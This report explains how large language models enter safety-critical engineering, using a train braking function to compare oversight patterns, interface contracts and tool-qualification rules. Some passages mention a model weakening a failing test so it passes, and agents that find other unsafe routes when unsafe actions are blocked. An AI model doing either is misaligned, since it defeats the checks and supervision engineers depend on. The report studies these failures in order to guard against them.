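# Generative AI in safety-critical engineering: LLM-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and specification front-end patterns

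## Safety-critical development and where generative models enter it

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with control systems whose malfunction could injure people or damage property or the environment. It covers railway signalling, flight controls, car steering and the emergency shutdown of chemical plants. Each industry has standards for how engineers specify, build, test and justify such systems. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable equipment, ISO 26262 adapts its approach to road vehicles, and European railways follow EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129.

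Engineers in these industries have begun to use large language models (LLMs), generative models that produce text, code or formal notation from a prompt. In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the automotive engineers' association SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) judge that recent gains in capability have made LLMs attractive for almost every task in safety-critical engineering, although they remain prone to errors. The damage an error can do depends on where in development it occurs and on what checks come between it and the finished product.

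### Hazards and safety functions

IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) uses the same definition. A train that runs faster than the track allows is a hazard because it may derail on a curve or reach a level crossing before people have had time to get clear. A safety function brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, in respect of one specific hazardous event. Under IEC 61508, designers should first try to make the design itself safe, then add safety functions, and leave information for users until last.

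Every section uses one such function as its example. A train protection system must brake when the train's speed exceeds the limit by more than 5 km/h for more than 0.5 seconds. The numbers are illustrative, but the European Train Control System (ETCS) has a more elaborate version of this function. According to the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), the on-board computer calculates several times per second the distance the train would need to slow down or stop. It shows the driver a permitted speed, gives a warning if the train exceeds it, and commands the emergency brake if the driver still does not react in time. The computer commands a separate braking system, so "must brake" in the example means "must issue the brake command".

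### Random and systematic failures

Urribarri (2025), a safety engineer at Toyota's software company Woven, distinguishes two ways a safety function can fail in the talk *LLVM in the Automotive Industry*. Random failures occur only in hardware, as parts age. Systematic failures occur in both hardware and software, come from design or production errors, and are usually reproducible.

Random hardware failures and systematic faults also need different remedies. If a speed sensor on the train wears out, a second sensor can take over. But if a programmer typed 50 where the requirement has 5, every train with that software has the same fault, and a second computer running the same program will make the same error. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes a systematic fault. ISO/IEC note that functional safety concentrated on random hardware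 failures until software took over more of the safety functions, and then shifted its emphasis to mistakes people introduce during design and development. Errors that an LLM introduces into a requirement or a source file are also systematic faults.

An incident on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales shows how such a fault can stay hidden. The line uses ETCS, and its temporary speed restrictions reach drivers by radio, with no trackside signs. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Report 17/2019 Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the computer that sends those restrictions restarted late on 19 October 2017 and did not reload them, but the signallers' screen showed them as loaded. The next morning a train travelled at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction meant to give people at a level crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt. The onboard speed supervision could not prevent this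 because it enforces whatever limit it receives.

The designers had intended signallers to check the upload independently by looking at the screen. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) explains that a single point of failure in the software affected both the upload and the display, so the check failed along with the upload.

### Integrity levels

The ETCS on-board equipment has a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for failing to command the brakes when it should. The European Railway Agency distinguishes this figure from the reliability of the brakes themselves. The rate amounts to one failure in roughly 114,000 years of continuous running, so no test campaign could confirm it for software by observation.

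The standards therefore grade the rigour of development. Each safety function receives an integrity level according to the risk it has to control, and a higher level requires more demanding techniques and more independent review. IEC 61508 and the railway standards use safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, and avionics uses development assurance levels (DAL), where A is the strictest. The Cambrian restrictions should have had SIL 4 protection. ORR (2024), the British rail regulator, reports that the supplier has since changed the architecture and added memory that keeps the restrictions through a restart.

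For software, an integrity level thus mainly describes how people worked, and engineers infer from this that few dangerous faults remain. That inference is harder to justify when an LLM is involved, because it rests on long experience with human engineers and conventional tools, and nobody has comparable experience with an LLM as either.

### From hazard analysis to assurance argument

Development starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, how badly and how often. For the train, this analysis identifies the overspeed hazard, the need for a braking function and its integrity level. The team then writes a system requirement, derives software requirements from it, divides the software into modules, designs each module and writes the code. Tests follow in the opposite order, from single modules up to the complete system. Work products such as requirements, source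 files, tests and reports are called artefacts, and the toolchain is the sequence of tools and reviews they pass through.

Verification checks whether an artefact meets what the previous step specified, for instance whether the code implements the module design. Validation checks whether the result does what its users need. The railway software standard EN 50128 requires both because, as RAIB point out, nobody can test every combination of variables in complex control software.

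The braking example shows how a function can pass verification and still fall short in validation. In a worked example for a train at 160 km/h, the European Railway Agency allows for a speed measurement error of 2.98 per cent, or nearly 5 km/h. If the limit is 160 km/h and the train is travelling at 169 km/h, the instrument may read 164 km/h. The excess then appears to be 4 km/h, and the brake stays off. The code meets the requirement if "speed" means measured speed. ETCS avoids the problem by calculating with the worst-case speed, but the one-sentence requirement doesn't specify which speed to use, so someone has to notice the ambiguity.

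Finally, the team assembles an assurance argument, a structured, evidence-based case that the system is safe enough for its purpose. Railways call it a safety case, and an independent assessor reviews it. On the Cambrian line in Wales, this step failed as well. The supplier based its justification on documents from another project that was still under development. A later design change in that project happened to fix the flaw, but the change was never made on the Cambrian line. According to RAIB, neither the infrastructure owner, Network Rail, nor the independent assessor noticed that the design documents didn't clearly define how the display would get correct data. So little of the original design record survived that the supplier had to reverse-engineer its own software for the investigation.

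No language model was involved in this. It is a useful baseline for judging LLMs fairly, because human authors and reviewers also let errors through.

### A model in the product and a model in the toolchain

ISO/IEC distinguish three uses of AI in their report:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that recognises obstacles on the track and triggers the brake.
- Conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, such as ordinary speed supervision on a train that an AI system drives.
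- AI that helps to design and develop safety functions, such as an LLM that drafts the code of the braking function.

The subject here is the use of AI in development. The finished train carries conventional software, and the model stays in the engineering office.

An assurance argument has to show different things for a neural network on the train and an LLM in the toolchain. The neural network must behave acceptably on inputs that nobody has seen, with no time for review. For road vehicles, that problem is covered by a separate document, ISO 8800, which Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) describes as an extension of ISO 26262 to learned behaviour. The LLM produces a fixed file that engineers can read, run tools on and reject before any train depends on it, so the model can be wrong quite often without harm as long as something catches the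 errors. The risk from the LLM is indirect. Urribarri warns that development software in general can introduce an error or fail to detect one, and that either can undermine a well-designed system.

The standards have only begun to address this use. The final draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), classifies AI by usage level and reserves two levels, B1 and B2, for AI that engineers use only during development, for example as an "offline support tool". B1 applies where the resulting function can make automated decisions, which on a plain reading includes automatic braking. But TR 5469 offers guidance and sets no requirements. According to the draft, mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some forbid it.

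The current software part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) sets requirements for support tools such as design tools, language translators and test tools, but it predates LLMs. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts the next edition in early 2027. A successor to TR 5469 with actual requirements is also in preparation. Its scope, given in the project notice *Artificial intelligence* from the German standards body DIN, extends the development use to "design, develop and verify". The addition of "verify" matters because a model used for verification can miss errors as well as make them. The standards have their own rules for deciding whether a tool needs formal evidence of its reliability, known as tool qualification.

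### What is different about a language model

Engineers already rely on tools that write code, compilers above all. Four properties set an LLM apart from them.

The first is that its output varies. An LLM builds text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a set of likely continuations, so the same prompt can give different programs on two runs. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) adds that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the output substantially, often in unexpected ways. If a compiler translated a construct correctly yesterday, that is good evidence that it will do so today, but an LLM's past success is much weaker evidence that it will succeed again.

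A generative model's errors can also be easy to miss, because they may look like careful work and reviewers tend to look harder at work that seems careless. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) lists typical errors in model-written vehicle logic: signals that do not exist, violations of the interfaces between components, and causes and effects in the wrong order. In the braking function, a model might read the limit from a plausibly named signal that no other unit supplies. It might also compare a speed in km/h with a limit in mph. This could happen on the Cambrian line, where the driver's display switches units when the train leaves ETCS territory.

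A third difference is that no complete specification of the model's behaviour exists. Testers can compare a compiler's output with the language definition, but no document defines what an LLM should return when an engineer asks for a braking function. ISO/IEC list the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI systems, along with limited test coverage and unpredictability. They are mainly concerned with AI inside products, but the same problem applies to LLMs used in development. Since nobody can verify the model against a specification, engineers have to verify each artefact it produces.

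Finally, vendors replace models within months, while railway equipment stays in service for decades. The Cambrian installation entered full service in 2011, and the regulator was still recording corrections to it in 2024. An engineer who has to modify the braking code years later may find that the model that drafted it is no longer available and that its successor responds differently to the same prompt.

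Otten and colleagues base these concerns on the literature and do not measure how often current models make such errors in safety-critical work. Engineers can use the properties to decide what to guard against, but they need experiments on particular tasks to estimate error rates.

### Where a model could touch the braking function

LLMs can contribute at nearly every stage of the lifecycle. Otten and colleagues mention drafting requirements, supporting design, generating test cases and collecting evidence for release. The following examples apply these uses to the braking function, each with an invented but plausible error.

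| Stage | What the model drafts | An error that reads well |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A list of ways the train could run too fast | The list omits a limit that is missing or out of date, as on the Cambrian line |
| Requirement | The sentence with the 5 km/h and 0.5 second thresholds | The sentence leaves open whether "speed" means measured or worst-case speed |
| Design | Modules for speed, limit, timer and brake command | One module expects a signal that no other module sends |
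| Code | The comparison and the timer | The timer restarts whenever a single reading dips below the threshold |
| Test | Cases on either side of both thresholds | Every case holds the speed steady, so the timer always runs to the end |
| Safety report | The argument that the function meets its integrity level | The text cites the tests as evidence for fluctuating speeds |

The timer error is the most instructive of these. Suppose the software reads the speed every 0.1 seconds, and a noisy sensor gives one low reading every 0.4 seconds. Each low reading resets the timer before it reaches 0.5 seconds, so the brake never comes on, however long the train runs too fast. A reviewer might defend the code, because "for more than 0.5 seconds" can mean more than half a second without interruption.

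If the same model then writes the tests from the same reading of the sentence, the tests will pass, and a safety report built on them will look complete. The toolchain then has the same flaw as the Cambrian signalling system, where one mistake disabled both the function and the check on it. Safety therefore depends heavily on what checks the model's work and how independent that check is. Both differ according to whether the model drafts for a conventional checking program, translates requirements for other tools to process, or acts while a person supervises.

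## Three roles for a model and the contract that defines each

The same LLM can draft a braking function, translate its requirement into mathematical notation, or work through a list of changes while an engineer watches. These roles differ in what the model produces, who or what accepts its output, when acceptance happens, and which errors can still get through. An error that passes every check and review is called an escape. No functional safety standard appears to standardize names for these roles, so the definitions that follow are working definitions.

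### What happens in each pattern

In the LLM-in-the-loop pattern, the model drafts an artefact, a checker accepts or rejects it, and a rejection goes back to the model as feedback. A checker is a conventional program that gives a repeatable verdict on whether an artefact meets a stated specification. Compilers are checkers, and so are model checkers, which examine every reachable state of a design. *UPPAAi* (2026), an extension of the model checker UPPAAL, follows the pattern closely. The LLM proposes a model of a system with timing constraints, UPPAAL examines it exhaustively, and the result guides the next attempt. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) applies a similar cycle to Java programs.

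For the braking function, the LLM would write the code and a prover would try to show that the code issues the brake command whenever the specification requires it. The prover must accept the code before anyone uses it. Errors escape if the prover is faulty or if the specification is wrong or incomplete, because the prover checks the code only against the specification.

A specification front-end only translates plain language into a formal specification, which is a requirement in a notation with exact mathematical meaning. Conventional tools do everything after that. Let v(s) be the train's speed and L(s) the limit at time s, both in km/h. One possible translation of the braking requirement is:

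At every time t, if v(s) > L(s) + 5 for all s from t − 0.5 to t, then the brake command is on at time t.

A parser can confirm that such a formula is well formed, but a person has to judge its fidelity, meaning whether it expresses what the engineers meant. This formula requires half a second without interruption, and it doesn't specify whether v is the measured or the worst-case speed. The faulty timer described earlier, which restarts at every low reading, satisfies it, so a prover would accept code that never brakes when the sensor is noisy.

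In the human-on-the-loop pattern, the model acts without prior approval while a person monitors it and can intervene. The model usually works as an agent, selecting and calling tools over many steps. For example, it might rename the speed signal in every module, rerun the tests and update the links between requirements and code. Each step takes effect immediately, and the supervisor accepts it by not objecting. An error escapes if nobody notices it before other work depends on it.

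| Question | LLM-in-the-loop | Specification front-end | Human-on-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model produce? | A draft artefact, such as a source file | A formal specification | Completed steps, such as edits and test runs |
| Who or what accepts it? | A checker | A parser for the form, a person for the meaning | A supervisor, by not intervening |
| When? | Before anyone uses the draft | Before the first tool processes the specification | During the run or afterwards |
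| What can escape? | Errors in the specification or the checker | A well-formed specification with the wrong meaning | Whatever the supervisor misses or sees too late |

LLM-in-the-loop describes the model's place in a workflow, human-on-the-loop describes the person's place, and specification front-end describes what the model writes. One toolchain can therefore combine all three. For example, an agent could translate the braking requirement into a formula, wait for an engineer to confirm the formula, revise its code until a prover accepts it, and then update the project's records under supervision. An assurance argument has to identify the pattern used at each step, because an engineer's supervision of the record-keeping is no evidence that the formula is right.

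Other authors use the same words differently. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, distinguishes three meanings of "loop": an ordinary programming loop, an agent's internal cycle of calling tools and reading the results, and a written work order with a trigger, a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) lists four ways to join a model to a verifier: sequential pipelines, iterative refinement, hybrid verification and "verifier-as-oracle". Of these, iterative refinement is closest to LLM-in-the-loop.

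The disagreement over "on the loop" matters more in practice. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) describes engineers on the loop as building and maintaining the agent's harness, which is the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that steer it. If an agent writes a bad braking function, an engineer in the loop corrects the function, while an engineer on the loop changes the harness so that the next attempt comes out right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "on the loop" for monitoring and intervening on exceptions, as this report does, and adds "over the loop" for setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. Morris's engineer is arguably nearer to "over" than to "on". If a safety case claims a human on the loop, an assessor still has to ask whether that person watches individual steps at all.

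### Boundaries with similar arrangements

Human-in-the-loop means that a person approves each consequential step before it takes effect, so a change stays pending if the person does nothing. Under human-on-the-loop, the change stands unless the person intervenes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human-in-the-loop more broadly, to include giving feedback and labelling data. That definition suits a general discussion of oversight, but it would cover both arrangements, and an assurance argument has to specify which one applies.

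Teams can combine the two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering oversight according to what is at stake. For the braking function, an agent could edit a private working copy under supervision, but any change to the approved version would need a signature first.

Autocomplete under full review fits none of the three patterns. The model suggests a line, the engineer reads and accepts it, and the line then goes through the same inspection and tests as the engineer's own work. The existing safety argument for human-written code still largely applies, though plausible errors may be harder to spot. It stops applying once the model suggests whole files and engineers only skim them before accepting, even if the tool and its settings have not changed.

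None of the three definitions covers a model that controls a machine at run time, such as an LLM on the train. Much of the research on safe agents is about systems that act directly in the world, including household robots and customer service agents. Engineers can use this research to identify possible failure mechanisms, but its failure rates don't transfer to a toolchain whose output isn't used until someone releases it.

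### Why the contract needs enforcement

An interface contract states in writing what the model may receive, produce and do, and what must happen before anyone uses its output. The idea comes from Design by Contract, Bertrand Meyer's method for conventional software, in which each piece of code has preconditions that its caller must meet and postconditions that the code guarantees in return. Callers can rely on those guarantees once developers have verified the code, but an LLM offers none, so the program around it has to check every reply.

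Programs often fail to enforce this contract adequately. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a model. One AI agent read a description that contained no code and derived the contract each call should have. Another extracted the contract that the code enforces, and human reviewers checked the work. The programs made checks both before and after the call at 82 per cent of the call sites, but they failed to meet 63 per cent of the expected constraints, and only 5.3 per cent of the sites satisfied their whole contract.

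The 63 per cent figure depends on a judgement about what each contract should contain, and it comes from general-purpose agents, not railway toolchains. But the gaps had practical effects. Weng and colleagues tested 60 mechanisms behind gaps that an attacker might exploit and triggered 38 of them in running programs. A small code fix stopped all 38. In one case, a coding agent checked whether a reply contained code and then ran that code without checking whether anyone had approved it.

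The study ranks constraints by how strongly the program enforces them. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model that nothing verifies. A code-checked constraint is backed by code that rejects or repairs violations. A capability-bound constraint is one the model has no means of breaking. For example, a team could apply the rule that the model must not change the braking function's tests by writing it into the prompt, having a script reject any draft that touches the test files, or running the model under an account that cannot write to them. A safety argument should give very little weight to prompt-only constraints, which made up 67 per cent of the constraints that the programs applied through the prompt.

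### The clauses

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) sets out a detailed contract for business agents, and several of its clauses also apply to safety engineering. Song illustrates the method with worked examples but reports no controlled experiment, so the main argument for these clauses is the failures they would prevent.

A contract first specifies which documents the model may receive, in which versions and from which sources. If an LLM reads last year's hazard log, its answer will be out of date, however careful its reasoning. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that contracts must also cover the provenance of information that crosses an interface, because an agent may otherwise act on text from an unvetted source.

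The input clause also has to cover missing information. Song distinguishes a successful search that found nothing from a failed search and from an outdated result. If the hazard database is offline, "no further hazards found" is false, and the model should withhold its conclusion and name the missing source. Similarly, on the Cambrian line, missing speed restrictions had the same effect as no restrictions.

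The output grammar defines the exact form of an acceptable reply, such as one C function with a given signature, or formulas that use only signals from an approved glossary. A parser can then reject anything else, including invented signals. A strict grammar also stops the model from adding a persuasive explanation that might influence a reviewer, but it cannot show that the content is right.

A contract needs a separate clause for permitted actions because code can do something harmful while computing the right result. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) address this problem for modules in Scania trucks. Their contracts list a module's entry points, the functions in other modules that it may call, and the order of those calls. A braking function that also called the door controls might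 satisfy a prover that checks only the brake command, but it would violate such a contract. The team estimates that each interface contract took about one working day to write. Their tool rejects forbidden calls but does not yet check the call order.

An example module in the same paper shows the limits of such a contract. Its timer counts up while the sensor reports a problem and down otherwise. With the noisy speed sensor from the earlier example, a braking timer of this design would reach its threshold within a second, whereas one that restarts instead of counting down never would. Both designs could call the same functions and satisfy the same interface contract, so distinguishing them requires a separate specification of the timer's behaviour.

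For a model that acts on files and tools directly, the clause lists tools and access rights. The French railway software company CLEARSY, for example, gives its model only a restricted tool interface. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* recommends separating reversible actions, such as editing a working copy, from irreversible ones, such as overwriting the only record of a test run, and asking for stronger justification before the irreversible ones. *Agent Contracts* (2026) adds budgets, such as 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or 50 calls to outside services, after which the agent has to stop.

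Pinned versions identify the exact model, prompt and settings. Song points out that an agent's behaviour can change without any code edits by the team, because a provider retires a model or a policy owner revises a rule. Average scores can hide a serious regression. In Song's example, a new release raises accuracy from 86 to 91 per cent but introduces a 4 per cent regression on a rule that must never fail. Pinning lets the team see when earlier test results no longer apply, though it does not make the output repeatable. A pin on a vendor-hosted model lasts only as long as the vendor keeps that version available, so a railway team may prefer a model whose files it can archive.

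The provenance log records, for each artefact, the inputs, the model, prompt and checker versions, the verdict and the person who acted on it. The lack of such a record hampered the Cambrian investigation. A log also helps with ordinary faults, because engineers who find an error in one model-drafted module can look up what else came from the same prompt.

The verdicts have to include more than "pass" and "fail". Amilon and colleagues note that a module that fails to verify may still be correct, because the tools may have been unable to prove it. Song adds an "indeterminate" verdict and counts it as a failure for safety rules. Under that rule, a prover that runs out of time has not accepted the braking code. People also need more than two options. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's agent platform lets an operator approve a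 proposed action, modify it or add context.

The contract also has to state what happens after a rejection or no response. Afoud and Wu (2026) observe in *VReAct* that a common type of agent, when it can make no progress, keeps running until an outside budget stops it instead of reporting failure. Their design lets the agent decline the task. Macedo requires every run to end in a named state, such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, and never counts an error or an empty budget as success. Of the fifty published agent loops Macedo examined, 74 per cent named their end states.

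A model can also respond to a rejection by trying another bad approach. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of agents that handle customer transactions. Even with 94 per cent of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. A contract for the braking function might therefore allow five attempts and then pass the task and all the failed drafts to an engineer.

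Finally, a named owner approves the contract and is accountable for it. In Song's scheme, approval requires a review, and authors cannot approve their own contracts. Song also explains that ownership affects quality because a coding assistant working from a prose document fills each gap with its own default, and nobody reviews those defaults until one fails. The choice between measured and worst-case speed could easily become such a default, so the owner has to settle it in writing. The owner also needs the authority to stop the tool's use if the model, the checker or the project changes.

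### How the clauses differ by pattern

The entries below apply the clauses to the braking function. They are illustrations and do not come from a standard.

| Clause | LLM-in-the-loop | Specification front-end | Human-on-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | The approved specification, header files and the checker's last report | The approved requirement and a glossary of signals with units | The task description and a working copy of the project |
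| Output grammar | One source file with fixed function signatures | Formulas in one notation, with signals from the glossary only | A set of changes, with a log entry for each action |
| Permitted actions | Submit a draft; no write access to the specification or checker | Return text; no other tools | Use listed tools on the working copy; no release and no deletion of records |
| Pinned versions | Model, prompt and checker | Model, prompt, notation and glossary | Model, prompt, tools and access rights |
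| Provenance log | Every draft with its verdict | Every formula with its source sentence and its reader's name | Every action with its time, and every intervention |
| Verdicts | Accepted, rejected, undecided | Malformed, unread, confirmed, wrong meaning | Running, paused, stopped, confirmed |
| Rejection or silence | The report goes back to the model, and after five attempts to an engineer; a timeout counts as a rejection | The formula returns to the requirement's author; an unread formula goes no further | The agent restores the last confirmed state; it pauses if the supervisor is absent |
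| Named owner | The engineer responsible for the module's specification | The engineer responsible for the requirement | The supervisor on duty |

The same contract clause can matter more in one pattern than in another. If a sound checker examines every draft against a complete specification, a change of model mostly affects how many attempts the task takes. With a human on the loop, a change of model can undermine supervision, because the supervisor has learned from one version where to look for mistakes. For a specification front-end, the glossary probably deserves the most care. A formula that compares km/h with mph is well formed, so a parser can detect the mismatch only if the glossary gives the units.

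### Other ways to classify the same tools

Thomas and Wagner sort uses of LLMs in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, impact and artefact observability. Observability seems to mean how easily engineers can tell from the artefact itself whether it is right. The four questions above do not cover this directly, so the category is a useful addition. A trained reader can examine every symbol of a one-line formula, but nothing in a long hazard analysis shows which hazard it omits. Two specification front-ends with the same contract could differ greatly in observability if one produced a single line and the other forty pages.

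Otten and colleagues use a matrix of autonomy and impact to assign one of four risk levels. Their autonomy scale rises from assisted (the model improves what a person wrote) to guided (a person confirms each suggestion), supervised (a person monitors and intervenes) and fully automated. In one of their examples, an LLM checks requirements and proposes better wording, and the user approves every change. They rate its autonomy as guided, its impact as medium and the resulting risk as low.

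Guided use corresponds to human-in-the-loop, and supervised use to human-on-the-loop. LLM-in-the-loop has no obvious place on the scale, which measures human control but not checks by programs. If a prover accepts the braking code and it then goes straight to the build system, the use still counts as fully automated and high-risk, just as it would without the check. Otten and colleagues require comprehensive validation for high-risk uses, however, and a checker can contribute to that validation. A team can use the matrix to determine how much assurance a use needs and the pattern to identify where that assurance could come from.

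In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) distinguishes four levels by the relationship between an AI-based system and its human end user. At Level 0 the system gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions, and at Level 1 it assists a person. At Level 2 it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with limited or no real-time intervention. A 2024 EASA concept paper defines Levels 1 to 3 more precisely. At Level 1 the person takes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2 the system can act, but the person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3 the system has full authority, either with remote monitoring (3A) or with no end user involved (3B). That paper's guidance stops at Level 2, and a draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June extends it to Level 3.

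EASA devised these levels for AI in aviation operations, where the end user is typically a pilot or an air traffic controller. Applied by analogy to a toolchain, Level 2 corresponds to human-on-the-loop, which approaches Level 3A if the supervisor only checks occasionally. An agent that waits for approval and then edits the file itself also belongs at Level 2, because the system carries out the action. The levels therefore do not separate prior approval from supervision, which is the main difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. For AI-based tools, EASA proposes a test closer to the four questions, in which the amount of evidence required depends partly on whether someone verifies the tool's output fully and independently.

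### Hard cases

Suppose a model writes both the braking code and the tests, and a conventional test runner reports that every test passes. This is not yet LLM-in-the-loop, even though the test runner is a program that gives repeatable results, because a checker needs a stated specification and nobody has accepted the tests that serve as one here. The model could also make a failing test pass by weakening it. Macedo's rule is that whoever makes a thing should not approve it. Amilon and colleagues apply the same principle when they treat requirements, specifications and verification tools as trusted and the implementation as untrusted. The arrangement becomes LLM-in-the-loop once an engineer has accepted the tests and the model can no longer change them, although code and tests from separate authors can still share a misreading of the requirement.

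In another team, one person approves 200 changes an hour, which allows 18 seconds per change without a break. This is formally human-in-the-loop, because nothing takes effect without approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that such control turns into rubber-stamping at high throughput, and the Singapore Consensus reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts. The approver may still notice a bizarre change and stop it, which is roughly what a supervisor on the loop does. An assessor should therefore treat the arrangement as human-on-the-loop at best. It is worse in one respect, because the log holds 200 signatures an hour that look like evidence of review. A contract that relies on approval should limit the rate and require the log to show what the approver examined. The limit has to depend on the type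 of change, since 18 seconds may be plenty for trivial ones such as corrected spelling in comments.

The third team uses a model to write a formal specification that nobody reads. The parser accepts the formula, a code generator turns it into a program, and a prover confirms that the program matches the formula. Because nobody has accepted the formula's meaning, this is not a specification front-end as defined here. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of LLM translations into a formal language for planning problems had the correct meaning. That figure is a poor guide to current models on railway requirements, because the notation is different and the survey includes studies from as early as 2022, but it does show that a translation can satisfy a parser and still be wrong. The contract can address this with a capability-bound rule under which the code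 generator accepts only formulas signed by the engineer responsible for the requirement. Before signing, that engineer must work through at least one case in which the brake should come on and one in which it should not.

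## How safety standards decide whether a tool must be qualified

Under safety standards, a project decides whether a tool must be qualified by working out what the tool's errors could do to the product and whether anything would catch them. The tool needs qualification only if an error could affect the product without being caught. Qualification is evidence that the project can rely on the tool for a stated use. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that in avionics a vendor can sell reusable evidence, but a tool is only ever qualified for a specific system.

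The tool to classify is an LLM that turns the braking requirement into a C source file. Only the railway standard applies to a train, so to apply the other standards we imagine the same function in a car at ASIL D and in an aircraft at level A, the strictest grade in each standard.

### ISO 26262: impact, detection and confidence

Part 8, Clause 11 of ISO 26262 first classifies a tool by its impact. According to Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, a tool is rated TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related item nor fail to reveal one. A program that books meeting rooms is TI1. Tools that don't meet this criterion are rated TI2, including the LLM, because its output goes into the car.

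The team then rates tool error detection (TD), its confidence that some measure will prevent or detect the tool's erroneous output. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. For a TI2 tool, TD1 leads to TCL1, TD2 to TCL2 and TD3 to TCL3. Despite the name, a higher level means that the tool needs more evidence. Only TCL2 and TCL3 tools need to be qualified.

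Most of the work is justifying the detection rating. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues do this by listing the potential errors for each use of a tool, meaning anything that could go wrong with a tool of that type, whether or not anyone has seen it happen. The team assigns each error a check, which detects it afterwards, or a restriction, which prevents it by limiting the inputs or functions in use. The whole tool gets the rating of its worst-covered error.

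For the braking code, a short list of potential errors might be:

- The code compares speed and limit wrongly.
- It reads a signal that no other unit supplies.
- It calls a function it has no business calling, such as the door controls.
- It takes too long to run on the target processor.

If engineers only skim the file, none of these has reliable coverage, so the LLM is TD3 and TCL3. Suppose the team adds a prover that compares the code with an accepted specification, a build step that rejects unknown signals, a tool that rejects forbidden calls, and an analysis of the worst-case running time. The team can then argue for TD1, which lowers the LLM to TCL1. If the timing analysis is later removed, the LLM returns to TCL3, even though the prover works as well as before. Adding checks can save a lot of money. In one automotive toolchain of 37 tools, Slotosch and colleagues cut the number that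 needed qualification from 11 to one, mostly by adding cheap checks.

The prover needs a classification too. It could fail to reveal an error, so it is TI2, and if nothing downstream would catch its mistakes, it is TCL3. The obligation to qualify has therefore moved from the LLM to the prover. This is usually an improvement, because a prover has a defined task and its developers can test it against a definition of the right answer. Qualifying a prover still takes work, however. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, count 43 competition awards for the ESBMC model checker, which Cordeiro leads, but list compliance with safety standards among its open challenges.

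### DO-178C and DO-330: criteria and levels

In avionics, DO-178C determines whether a tool needs qualification and at which level, and its companion DO-330 lists the evidence required. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish these standards, says in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A tool that plays no part in showing compliance does not need qualification.

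DO-178C sorts the remaining tools by three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software and could therefore introduce an error. Tools under criteria 2 and 3 can only fail to detect an error, and they differ in how much the project claims from their results. For example, criterion 3 applies if the project uses a prover only to show that the braking code meets its detailed requirements, and criterion 2 applies if it also uses the proof to justify omitting another verification activity. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several successive verification filters, and using a criterion 2 tool removes one of them.

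The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), where TQL-1 is the most demanding. The values below follow guidance from the US regulator, the FAA, in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
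| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes TQL-5 as a full black-box approach because it requires no evidence of how the tool was developed. TQL-4, the next stricter level, requires a description of every tool function and verification that the tool complies with that description.

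An LLM that writes level A braking code that nobody verifies would be a TQL-1 tool. The Forum gives a similar example of TQL-1, a generator that turns diagrams into level A source code that nobody reviews against the diagrams. If the project verifies the source code independently of the LLM, the LLM needs no qualification. The prover then needs TQL-5 or TQL-4, depending on what the project claims for it.

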